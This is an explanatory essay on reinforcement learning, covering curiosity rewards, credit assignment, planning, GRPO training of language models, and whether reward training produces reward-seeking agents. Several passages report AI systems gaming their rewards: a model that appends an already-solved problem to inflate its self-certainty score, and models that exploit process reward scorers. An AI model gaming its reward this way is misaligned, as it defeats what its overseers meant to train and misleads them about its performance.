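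In the tutorial *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for control may get stuck with any object that has many settings it can change. A panel with 16 buttons and 16 matching lights offers 4 bits of control per step, more than the open floor, so the robot may keep pressing buttons. Belikov suggests that limited energy could break the habit, because a robot with a flat battery can't press anything. He proposes experiments to test this but reports no results from them.

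The number of steps also matters. In another of Belikov's examples, the final observation depends on whether two successive actions were the same or different. If each action is random, neither alone gives any information about the observation, but together they determine it. A robot that adds up its influence one step at a time therefore gets a total of 0 bits, while its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

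### Curiosity that leaves an agent less informed

Even an agent that maximises these rewards perfectly may not explore well. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) compares the evidence that agents collect when they maximise different rewards exactly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose one of two modes and cannot switch later. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, a colourful display keeps running and responds to button presses according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

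An agent that inspects ends up at least as well informed as one that plays, because it can toss coins and use the known rule to produce a record just like the one it would have obtained by playing. A playing agent can't reproduce the result of inspection, because a silent record, however long, is compatible with both an alarm that never rings and one that rings later. If the agent has to say which alarm it faces, its error is at least one half in one of the two cases.

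Viteri and colleagues prove that several standard rewards nevertheless favour play. A count-based bonus favours it when summed over at least 64 steps, because the display produces a greater variety of observations. Surprise favours it for every discount factor below 1, and so does empowerment, because the buttons control the display. In separate small examples, agents that maximise occupancy read an important unknown bit with probability only 1/3, and agents that maximise the DIAYN objective read it with probability at most 1/2.

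Information gain does better. With discounting, it always favours inspecting the alarm. Without discounting, every policy eventually collects the same 2 bits, so the total doesn't distinguish inspection from play. The choice of formula also matters. Suppose one action reveals four random bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 per step, or 3 in total. The second earns more despite revealing less, because the agent updates its probabilities three times instead of once.

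The paper also gives conditions under which curiosity works. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, a strictly more informative policy always scores higher on undiscounted information gain.

The alarm result sets a demanding standard because it measures the agent's error in the worst possible world. After ten silent alarm checks, an agent that uses the paper's assumed probabilities gives a later ring only about a 0.1 per cent chance, so for most purposes it has nearly learned the answer. The theorems also concern the best policy for each reward, and an agent may pick up other evidence while it learns that policy. They still refute the assumption that maximising a curiosity reward must be the best way to find things out.

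### Twenty motives and a fruit fly

Animals provide a different test because they explore without an assigned task. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, also from October 2026, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic objectives. The fly's network chose among seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left and grooming, and training lasted 50 million decisions for each objective. The researchers then froze the networks and placed the simulated fly on a virtual ball in the dark, as in an earlier experiment with nine real flies.

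In real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts whether the fly will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues looked for the same relationship in their networks, where guessing the turn would be right half the time. They also tested how well recent movement alone predicted the turn, and how much the preference for left or right varied between runs.

| | Prediction from internal activity | Prediction from movement | Spread of left–right preference |
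|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.90 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 2.27 |
| Never Give Up, a novelty reward | 65.4% | 66.3% | 1.46 (six of nine runs) |

DIAYN matched the flies best overall. Its internal activity was more predictive than its movement by about the same ratio as in flies, and its skills differed from one another about as much as individual flies did. Nine of the 20 objectives produced either no turns or turns in only one direction. The researchers suggest that each fly may follow a fairly fixed strategy while the population covers many.

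The match is weaker evidence about flies' motives than it may appear. Each objective had only one training run, so luck could have affected the ranking, and DIAYN's turns were much easier to predict than those of flies. DIAYN's network also receives a skill label as input and keeps it for a whole 30-minute run. If one skill mostly turns left, a decoder can predict many turns by recognising the skill, without finding anything like a plan. The fly data may have a similar problem because they pool turns from all nine animals. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, and the original experimenters attributed part of such preferences to how they had mounted each fly on the ball.

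### Agents that choose their own goals

All of these agents have a fixed rule for what counts as rewarding. People also invent new goals, such as visiting 46,495 pubs, which a man named Bruce Masters had done by 2014. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way for an agent to choose its goals. At the lower level it pursues a goal state $g$, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. At the upper level it selects $g$ by the prediction errors it expects along the way:

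$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \delta_t\Big] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is how much better things turn out than the agent predicted at step $t$. The intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the difference between the return the agent will get, $V_g$, and its current estimate of that return, $\hat V_g$.

Suppose the robot values the depot at 0.9 and would get 0.9 there. It values a sealed room at 0 and would get 0. It values the far end of aisle 9 at 0.2, but with some practice it would get 0.7. The expected errors are 0, 0 and 0.5, so it picks aisle 9. As it masters the route, its estimate rises to 0.7, the expected error falls to 0, and it looks for something else to do. The robot also can't keep the errors high by treating everything as rewarding, because its predictions would soon catch up.

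Gershman connects the idea with children's play. In one experiment he describes, four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil from within reach or jump for a higher one. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took the easy one, while those invited to make a game of it preferred to jump. His theory also predicts that an agent which overestimates its prospects will avoid information that would correct the estimate, as some people avoid medical tests.

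But the robot doesn't know $V_g$. If it knew that aisle 9 was worth 0.7, it could correct its estimate. Because it doesn't, it also has to predict which of its estimates will turn out too low. Gershman acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm.

**Autotelic agents** generate and pursue their own goals, so they need a way to choose which ones to practise. CURIOUS, a system built by Cédric Colas and colleagues in 2019, tracked its success rate on several kinds of goal for a simulated robot arm and practised most where that rate was changing fastest. It spent little time on goals it had mastered or couldn't influence, and it returned to skills it had begun to forget. Tracking a separate success rate for each kind of goal works for a handful of categories but not for thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent to predict its own progress from the wording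 of a goal, so practice on one goal also informs its predictions about similar ones. In both systems, designers still supply the set of possible goals and the rule for choosing among them.

### Language models that reward their own confidence

A language model can also produce its own training reward. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems without checking their answers. The reward was **self-certainty**, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next word as equally likely:

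$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution for the $i$-th word or word fragment of its answer, $U$ is the uniform distribution over its vocabulary, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two differ. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the more confident ones more probable. On mathematics benchmarks, this training worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and transferred better to writing code.

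The reward is almost the opposite of curiosity, because it rewards the model for being certain already, while curiosity rewards an agent most for what it doesn't yet know. It can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.7 on 60 of 100 problems, and with probability 0.3 on the other 40, where its most likely answer is wrong. It gets 54 right on average. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, it gets 60 right, though it has learned no new mathematics and now fails the other 40 every time. If the model's most likely answer is instead correct on only 40 problems and wrong on 60, the same training lowers its score from 46 to 40.

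Later results are consistent with this. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that several rewards based on a model's own confidence improved base models early in training, but that further training made them perform worse than they had at the start. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A model can earn this reward in full by giving the same answer to every question.

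Zhao and colleagues saw a related trick when they scored confidence with a fixed copy of the original model. The model in training learned to append a second problem that it had already solved, which raised its average certainty. As in the dark room, the model did this by finding something easy to predict. In their experiments, scoring with the current model, which changed along with its answers, prevented the trick.

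The early successes may also depend on the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with the Qwen family. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of the improvement after training on confidence may therefore come from abilities that almost any training would have brought out.

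### Is this still reinforcement learning?

In most of these systems, only the source of the reward has changed. Kutscher and colleagues passed all 20 of their objectives to the same learning algorithm, which adjusted the network just as it would have for a reward from a depot sensor. Barto and colleagues note that such algorithms generally work the same way whatever generates the reward. Gershman notes that one can also rewrite his two levels as an ordinary decision process by including the agent's current goal and internal state in the description of the situation.

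There is a stronger case that maximum occupancy differs from maximising reward, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present it as an alternative. Suppose an agent has two buttons that do nothing. Pressing each half the time gives 1 bit of action entropy, while always pressing the same one gives 0. No fixed rewards for the two buttons can make the even mixture strictly best, as with the owner who preferred to toss a coin for the antique. But if we treat the choice of probabilities as the action, entropy becomes an ordinary reward for that action, and the agent can maximise the discounted sum of entropy with the usual methods.

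An intrinsic objective can also guide an agent that isn't learning from reward. In a small study of 22 sets of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues computed the best three-step policies from the known probabilities, with no training. In the simulated fly, the intrinsic reward acted only during training. The foraging bird used its reward both as a score for its plans and as a bonus that changed with its recent history. It ate 409 worms because researchers had searched for the reward that would make it eat the most.

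## How does credit assignment relate to planning?

Suppose the warehouse robot takes 400 actions in a shift and receives a single reward of 1 at the end. It can't tell from that reward alone which actions helped. **Credit assignment** is the problem of working out which earlier actions, or which parts of an agent, were responsible for a result. In planning, the agent instead predicts the consequences of actions it could take.

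An agent has to divide credit over time, because a left turn at step 30 may have affected the outcome more than a pause at step 200. It also has to divide credit among its parts. If a delivery robot is late, the cause could be the network that reads labels or the program that drives the wheels. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski covers both cases by defining credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting pieces, such as rules, people or a neural network.

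### Credit for the parts of a system

In the 1970s John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, began to study learning systems made of many small rules that paid one another for services. An early method for handling these payments was the **bucket brigade**. A rule that produces a good output receives money and passes some of it to the rule that activated it, which passes some to the rule before that. Suppose "put the parcel down" receives 1 coin when the depot sensor fires, and each rule passes on half of what it gets. "Drive to the depot" then receives 0.5, and "pick up the parcel" receives 0.25.

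This method rewards a rule for activating a useful one, even if the first rule contributed nothing. A rule that activates "drive to the depot" when the robot would have driven there anyway receives the same 0.25. Demski recounts that such parasitic rules proved hard to eliminate. One group of researchers gave up on local rewards and instead evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set according to its overall performance.

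**Backpropagation**, the standard method for training neural networks, also passes credit back along a chain, but it calculates how much each parameter contributed, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the final error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Suppose a network multiplies its input, 1, by $w_1 = 2$ and then by $w_2 = 3$, giving 6 when the right answer is 5. If the error is half the squared difference, its derivative is 3 for $w_1$ and 2 for $w_2$, so training lowers $w_1$ by one and a half times as much as $w_2$. A parameter that can't affect the output has a derivative of 0 and gets no credit.

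Backpropagation works inside a network because the derivatives of every part are known. There is no known derivative linking a robot's left turn to a later delivery, but if the robot has a learned world model, it can use the model's derivatives instead. *Long-Term Credit Assignment via Model-based Temporal Shortcuts* takes this approach, adding connections between distant moments, and reports success on simple problems designed to test the method.

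### Credit for actions

**Policy gradient** methods don't need the derivatives of the warehouse. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the robot finishes a run, adds up its total reward $R$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make every action it took more probable, in proportion to $R$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. All 400 actions get the same credit, including any that did harm. The method still works on average because harmful actions occur more often in runs with a low total.

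Suppose the robot chooses between two doors, at first with equal probability. The left door gives a reward of 10 and the right door gives 11. Let $\theta$ be the robot's preference for the right door, so that it goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A run through the right door raises $\theta$ by 5.5 times the learning rate, and a run through the left door lowers it by 5 times the learning rate. The average change is +0.25 times the learning rate, where 0.25 is the slope of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$. But each change is at least 20 times as large as the average, and about half of them lower $\theta$ even though the right door gives more reward.

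Subtracting a **baseline** from the reward removes this noise. With a baseline of 10.5, the robot's average reward, the rewards for the two doors become −0.5 and +0.5. A run through either door then raises $\theta$ by 0.25 times the learning rate.

**Temporal-difference learning** doesn't wait for the end of a run. After each step it compares the old value estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

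$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In this one-step version, a reward changes only the estimate for the state the agent has just left. Q-learning, a related method, keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, so the agent can simply take the action with the highest one.

**Actor-critic** methods combine a policy, the actor, with a learned value function, the critic. They make the latest action more probable when $\delta_t$ is positive, meaning that the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less probable when $\delta_t$ is negative. The critic can thus give feedback on an action long before any reward arrives.

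### A corridor with five sections

Suppose the robot drives through a corridor of five sections and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the last. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sections have true values of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The table shows how one-step temporal-difference learning changes the estimates if they all start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so each update completely replaces the old estimate.

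| After pass | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 4 | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value moves back one section per pass, so the first section gets the right value only after the fifth pass. The Monte Carlo method, which learns from whole returns, needs one pass because the robot waits until the end and then credits every section with the discounted reward that followed it. A planner that knows the map and the goal can calculate the first section's value, $0.9^4 = 0.656$, before the robot's first pass.

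Temporal-difference learning is slow here partly because of the order of its updates. If the robot stores its first pass and replays it backward, all five estimates are correct after one replay. Some methods add later prediction errors to each update, weighting the error $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the first section's estimate reaches 0.43 after one pass.

The corridor example also makes the Monte Carlo method look better than it is, because nothing in the corridor is random. Suppose the reward arrives only half the time, and the robot has learned from many passes that the last section is worth 0.5. It then enters that section from a new side room and happens to receive the reward. The Monte Carlo method values the side room at 0.9. Temporal-difference learning uses the robot's existing estimate for the last section, so it gives the side room the correct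 value, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

A critic with the right values also makes it easier for the actor to learn. If the robot moves from section 3 to section 4, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. If it turns back to section 2, the error is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154, so the actor gets negative feedback immediately.

### When the reward moves

Now suppose the owner moves the reward to the exit of section 3, while the robot still drives to the end of the corridor. The true values become 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 and 0. Temporal-difference learning starts from its old estimates.

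| After pass | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 4 | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 1.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.629 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.466 | 1.629 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.466 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

It again needs five passes, and during them it temporarily values the first section at 1.466, which is more than any run can earn. This happens because the new reward is closer to the start than the old one, so its effect reaches the start first, and for two passes the estimate counts both rewards. The Monte Carlo method needs one pass, but in a large warehouse the robot would have to start a run from every shelf to correct every shelf's value.

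When the reward moves, the planner has to change only the reward's stored location. If nobody tells it about the move, it also needs a pass to discover the new location, but it can then recalculate the value of every place on its map, including those it didn't visit. The planner loses this advantage if a wall moves instead, because its map is wrong. A policy trained with REINFORCE contains neither a map nor values, so wherever the best turn has changed, the robot has to try the alternatives again, many times if the rewards are noisy.

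### Learning to predict and learning to act

Demski argues that learning to act is harder than learning to predict because an observation shows how to improve a prediction, but a reward doesn't show how to improve an action. If the robot gave aisle 4 a 20 per cent chance of being clear and finds it clear, it should raise that number. If it receives a reward of 7, it doesn't know which of its actions led to the reward, or whether another action would have led to 3 or 9.

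Demski calls this difference the **gradient gap**. He tentatively concludes that an agent has to learn to predict something first, usually expected value, and then use those predictions to improve its policy. He illustrates this with a company whose profits fall. A good model of the business lets its managers distinguish weak sales from high production costs, trace weak sales to a fault in the product, and ignore a fall caused by the wider economy.

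Many methods that researchers call "model-free" also rely on prediction or on strong assumptions. The critic in an actor-critic method makes predictions, though only of value. Other methods run a policy many times in a simulator, which somebody must build, or divide experience into **episodes**, such as single games of chess. An episode is a period whose rewards depend only on actions within it, and animals can't divide their lives into such periods.

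One of Demski's examples is an agent designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that needs no episodes. The agent decides for itself when to evaluate its latest changes, and undoes them if its average reward since making them is below its lifetime average. But if the environment subtracts the elapsed time from every reward, rewards keep falling whatever the agent does, so every change looks like a failure and the agent can't learn. AIXI, which predicts its rewards with a model, would not have this problem.

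Prediction alone doesn't reveal what an untried action leads to, however. A robot that has never opened the east door makes no prediction errors about what lies behind it, so its estimate for that door is a guess based on similar doors. A critic can store what the robot learned by trying alternatives and generalise from it, but someone or something has to try them first.

### Policy gradients as a counterexample

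REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, learns to prefer the right-hand door without making predictions or using information about what the other door would have earned. Policy gradient methods credit a reward to all the actions that came before it, and the errors cancel out on average. Readers raised these methods in reply to an earlier version of the essay, and Demski concedes that they weaken his argument. He also accepts that evolution improves designs directly, based on the reproductive success of each genome, although an individual animal can't learn that way during its life.

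A learned predictive part is therefore not necessary, but learning without one can take many more runs. In the two-door example, each update without a baseline differs from the average update by 5.25, while the average is only 0.25. The robot needs about 440 runs before the typical error in its estimate of the slope is as small as the slope. With the baseline of 10.5, which is a simple prediction of the reward, one run is enough.

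Demski still worries that the mistakes cancel out only if the agent gets into the same situation again and again. The real world might eventually repeat itself, but far too late to help. An agent without episodes can still credit all its earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. One can interpret this method as a crude model in which recent actions matter most, or as a reflection of the agent caring less about distant rewards. The second interpretation requires no assumption about causes.

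The worry about repetition is partly right. A neural policy doesn't need exactly the same situation twice, because training in one aisle changes its behaviour in similar aisles. But both the policy and a predictor have to generalise correctly for this to work. A model has a clear advantage when a decision comes only once. If a ramp may collapse under the robot, the robot can't average over many attempts, but it may be able to predict the result from its own weight and what it has learned about other ramps.

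### Forethought and hindsight

An agent can also use a world model to assign credit. In *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020) use "planning" to mean any internal processing that improves an agent's predictions or performance without new experience. A classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. Between real steps, a Dyna agent picks a state and an action, predicts the reward and the next state with its model, and updates its values as if the step had happened.

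After the robot's first pass through the original corridor, only the last section has the right value. A Dyna agent that picks sections at random has to pick the fourth, third, second and first in that order, which takes 20 imagined steps on average. With a **backward model**, which predicts the states that came before a given one, the agent can work back from the last section and finish in four steps.

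Chelu and colleagues found that whether planning works better forwards or backwards depends on how the environment's states are connected. In one test, 500 states led into 50, which led into 5. Planning backwards estimated the states' values more accurately, because each new result applied to many earlier states and each of those had few possible successors. When they reversed the numbers, so that 5 states led into 50 and those into 500, planning forwards did better, because a state's value was then an average over many possible futures and a backward update uses only one of them at a time.

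If hundreds of shelves in the warehouse share one corridor to the depot, a jam in that corridor lowers the value of being at any of those shelves, and planning backwards from the corridor spreads the correction quickly. Planning forwards is better suited to the dispatch desk, which may send the robot to any of 500 shelves.

Errors in the two kinds of model also have different effects. A faulty forward model can make an agent update the value of a real place using an imaginary future. A faulty backward model may make it update the value of an imaginary earlier place using real experience, which does little harm if the values are stored separately. It may do more harm in a neural network, where changing the value of an imaginary place can also change the values of real ones. In a small navigation task, random transitions harmed backward planning less than forward planning. Backward planning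 also found good behaviour faster when rewards were random, but it failed when they were extremely random.

Backward models have the drawback of depending on the agent's policy. Where the robot probably came from depends on how it usually drives. If its policy changes, the backward model becomes outdated, but a forward model of what follows a left turn is still correct.

### Values in place of deeper search

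Either a search of every possible future or a perfect set of action values would be enough for an agent to choose the best action. Most planners that use learned values have neither, so they combine a limited search with imperfect values. With five possible moves per step, looking two steps ahead means comparing only 25 sequences. From the start of the original corridor, a two-step search finds no reward. If the agent adds the learned value of the place where the search stops, it gets $0.9^2 \times 0.81 = 0.656$, the same answer as a search to the end.

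The learned values needn't be perfect. If they are wrong by at most 0.2 and the model is right, a two-step search with a discount factor of 0.9 gives value estimates that are wrong by at most about 0.16, and a ten-step search by at most about 0.07. But a longer search takes more computation and lets errors in the model accumulate over more steps.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, published in 2017, learned chess and Go by combining planning with credit assignment. It searched a tree of possible moves, using a neural network to suggest which moves to examine first and to estimate the value of each position where the search stopped. Training then moved the value estimates towards the final results of games and the suggestions towards the moves the search had found best, so each search improved the network that guided later searches.

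Its successor MuZero applies a similar search to a model it has learned. Chelu and colleagues place it among the methods that train the model to suit the planner. Such a model can leave out details that don't affect the agent's decisions, such as the pictures on a noisy television.

A planner also needs credit assignment after a failure. Suppose the robot plans to carry an antique across the loading bay and the antique breaks. Its model may have been wrong about the floor, its value estimate for the loading bay may have been too high, or its search may have skipped a better route. The robot may also have been unlucky, since a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success fails one time in five.

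Errors in the model are the easiest to find, because the robot can compare each predicted step with what it observed. Errors in the values take longer to correct, because the values depend on everything that follows. Flaws in how the robot searches are harder still to correct, because it can't learn from the breakage where an unexamined route would have led. AlphaZero addresses this by using the results of a long search to correct its network's initial move probabilities, but the network can't learn to favor a good move that the search consistently misses.

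### Planning inside model-free networks

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban give direct evidence that a network can plan without being designed to. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

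In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a recurrent network of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learned from reward over 250 million steps, without an explicit world model. Bush, Chung and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

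The researchers began with **probes**, simple classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted which direction the agent would next enter from and which way it would next push a box off. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate as it continued to compute.

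To test whether these internal routes caused the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the patterns found by the probes to the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed.

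| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, pattern from a probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, pattern from a probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is like changing the stored position of the depot to see whether the warehouse robot drives somewhere else. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples of the agent dropping a blocked route for a longer one.

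Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation in the network that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. Parts of the network's memory act as maps of the board. Each direction of movement has several maps, and others combine directions. On a "right" map for boxes, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Learned connections extend these paths a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls add negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.

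Erasing what all 59 of these maps had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 parts of the memory reduced it by 10.5 per cent. After the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks.

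The spread of these paths resembles the way value moves back through the corridor, but it changes the network's activity during play rather than its parameters during training. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path values to estimates of how good each action is, but note that longer paths don't get lower values. The network still usually takes the shorter path because it connects a box to a target sooner.

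This type of network suits Sokoban unusually well because each part of the network's memory corresponds to a square of the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

### One score for a long run

The training of language models often uses a form of credit assignment close to REINFORCE. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts the same task $G$ times. Each attempt gets a final score $R_i$, and its **advantage** is the difference from the group's average:

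$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Every token (a word or word fragment) gets the advantage of the attempt it belongs to.

*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule for ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out written instructions. The agent can take up to 50 steps and receives 10 for success, 0 for failure, and −0.1 for invalid actions. If two of eight attempts succeed and none contains an invalid action, the average score is 2.5, so every token gets an advantage of 7.5 in the successful attempts and −2.5 in the others. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a serious problem for difficult tasks, where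 every attempt may fail.

Demski's worry about repetition doesn't apply to GRPO, because the trainer deliberately restarts the same task. GRPO also uses the group's average reward as a baseline instead of a critic. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that training a separate critic takes a lot of compute and can be unstable in models of this size.

Simple credit of this kind was enough to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended) reports that the model's rewards came only from rules that checked its answers and their format. The rewards didn't cover readability, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained a successor model on examples of more readable reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language.

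DeepSeek's researchers also tried a **process reward model**, which scores each step of the reasoning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they gave it up because they found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and because the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. Adding up the scores of all steps can make such exploitation easier, because a model can make up for one false step, scored 0.1, by adding several harmless ones at 0.9. A method called PURE therefore values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, which extra steps can't raise.

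### What finer credit has gained

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, Zhang (2026) argues that a single score becomes less useful as tasks get longer. A model's answer to a hard mathematics problem can exceed 30,000 tokens. In one setup for software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, where a turn is one response from the model and the environment's reply. If a run fails because of a wrong command at turn 3, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake.

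One way to find the decisive step is to restart from intermediate points. Suppose six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step, but only two of eight from just after it. The step lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25, so its credit is −0.5. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates values by sampling continuations this way, and consistently outperformed PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, on several mathematical reasoning tasks. It also found that PPO's critic often failed to distinguish promising steps from unproductive ones. Sampling the extra continuations requires additional computation.

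*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) saves that computation by using the attempts it already has. If several attempts pass through the same state, it compares how they did after taking different actions there. Zhang reports that this method, GiGPO, did better than GRPO in ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop. *GAGPO* (2026) changed only the way GiGPO assigns credit, and its step-by-step advantages varied less than GiGPO's during the first 120 training steps in ALFWorld.

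Comparing actions taken in the same state requires deciding which states count as the same. A robot at the shelf with an empty gripper may still have all its parcels to deliver, or only one. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that when the same summary of a state describes different remaining problems, the comparison credits an action for work that earlier actions did.

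Another approach uses the probability of an action once the result is known. Suppose the robot turns left half the time and succeeds in 40 per cent of its runs, and 80 per cent of the successful runs include the left turn. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after a left turn is 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64, compared with 0.16 after a right turn. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts this idea to language models, estimating the hindsight probability by showing the model the outcome and evaluating its actions again. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself show whether an action caused success or merely preceded it.

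The survey lists other gains, each against a baseline chosen by the researchers who developed the method.

| Method | How it assigns credit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM | A critic learns by temporal differences | 8 times the sample efficiency of training on step labels from sampled continuations |
| SPRO | It removes a step and measures how far the chance of a right answer falls | 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO |
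| CARL | It updates only actions about which the model was uncertain | The same performance with 72% fewer gradient updates |
| TARL | A language model judges each turn | A pass rate over 6% higher on a tool-use benchmark |
| SHARP | It divides credit among several cooperating agents | 14.1% better on average than other multi-agent methods |

Zhang warns against using such figures to rank the methods, because the studies used different models, tasks and computing budgets. The figures do show that finer credit can speed up training or improve its results in particular settings.

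The survey also proves that a record of an agent's observations, actions and rewards may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden switch is up half the time. The robot happens to turn left whenever it is up and right whenever it is down, and it always delivers its parcel. In one warehouse, left always works and right fails when the switch is up, so left is better on average. In another, right always works and left fails when the switch is down, so right is better on average. The robot's records are identical in both. A trainer can find out which turn is better by restoring the exact situation and trying the other turn. This is possible in a simulated household, but much harder on a live website that has changed since the agent's visit.

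## Does training on reward produce an agent that pursues reward?

Credit assignment explains how a reward changes a policy, but not what goal the changed policy pursues. Training the warehouse robot on signals from the depot sensor might produce a robot that pursues the signals, one that tries to get parcels into the depot, or one that heads for anything that looks like the depot door. All three robots behave alike until they meet something new, such as a flap they can hold down.

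### Optimised and optimising

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, the AI safety researcher Vladimir Mikulik distinguishes being **optimised** for something from **optimising** for it. Evolution optimised humans for replication by keeping the designs that replicated well. Humans want things that correlate with replication, such as a family or a legacy, but if they wanted replication itself, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular. Bottle caps are a simpler case, because engineers have optimised them to keep bottles shut but the caps don't pursue anything.

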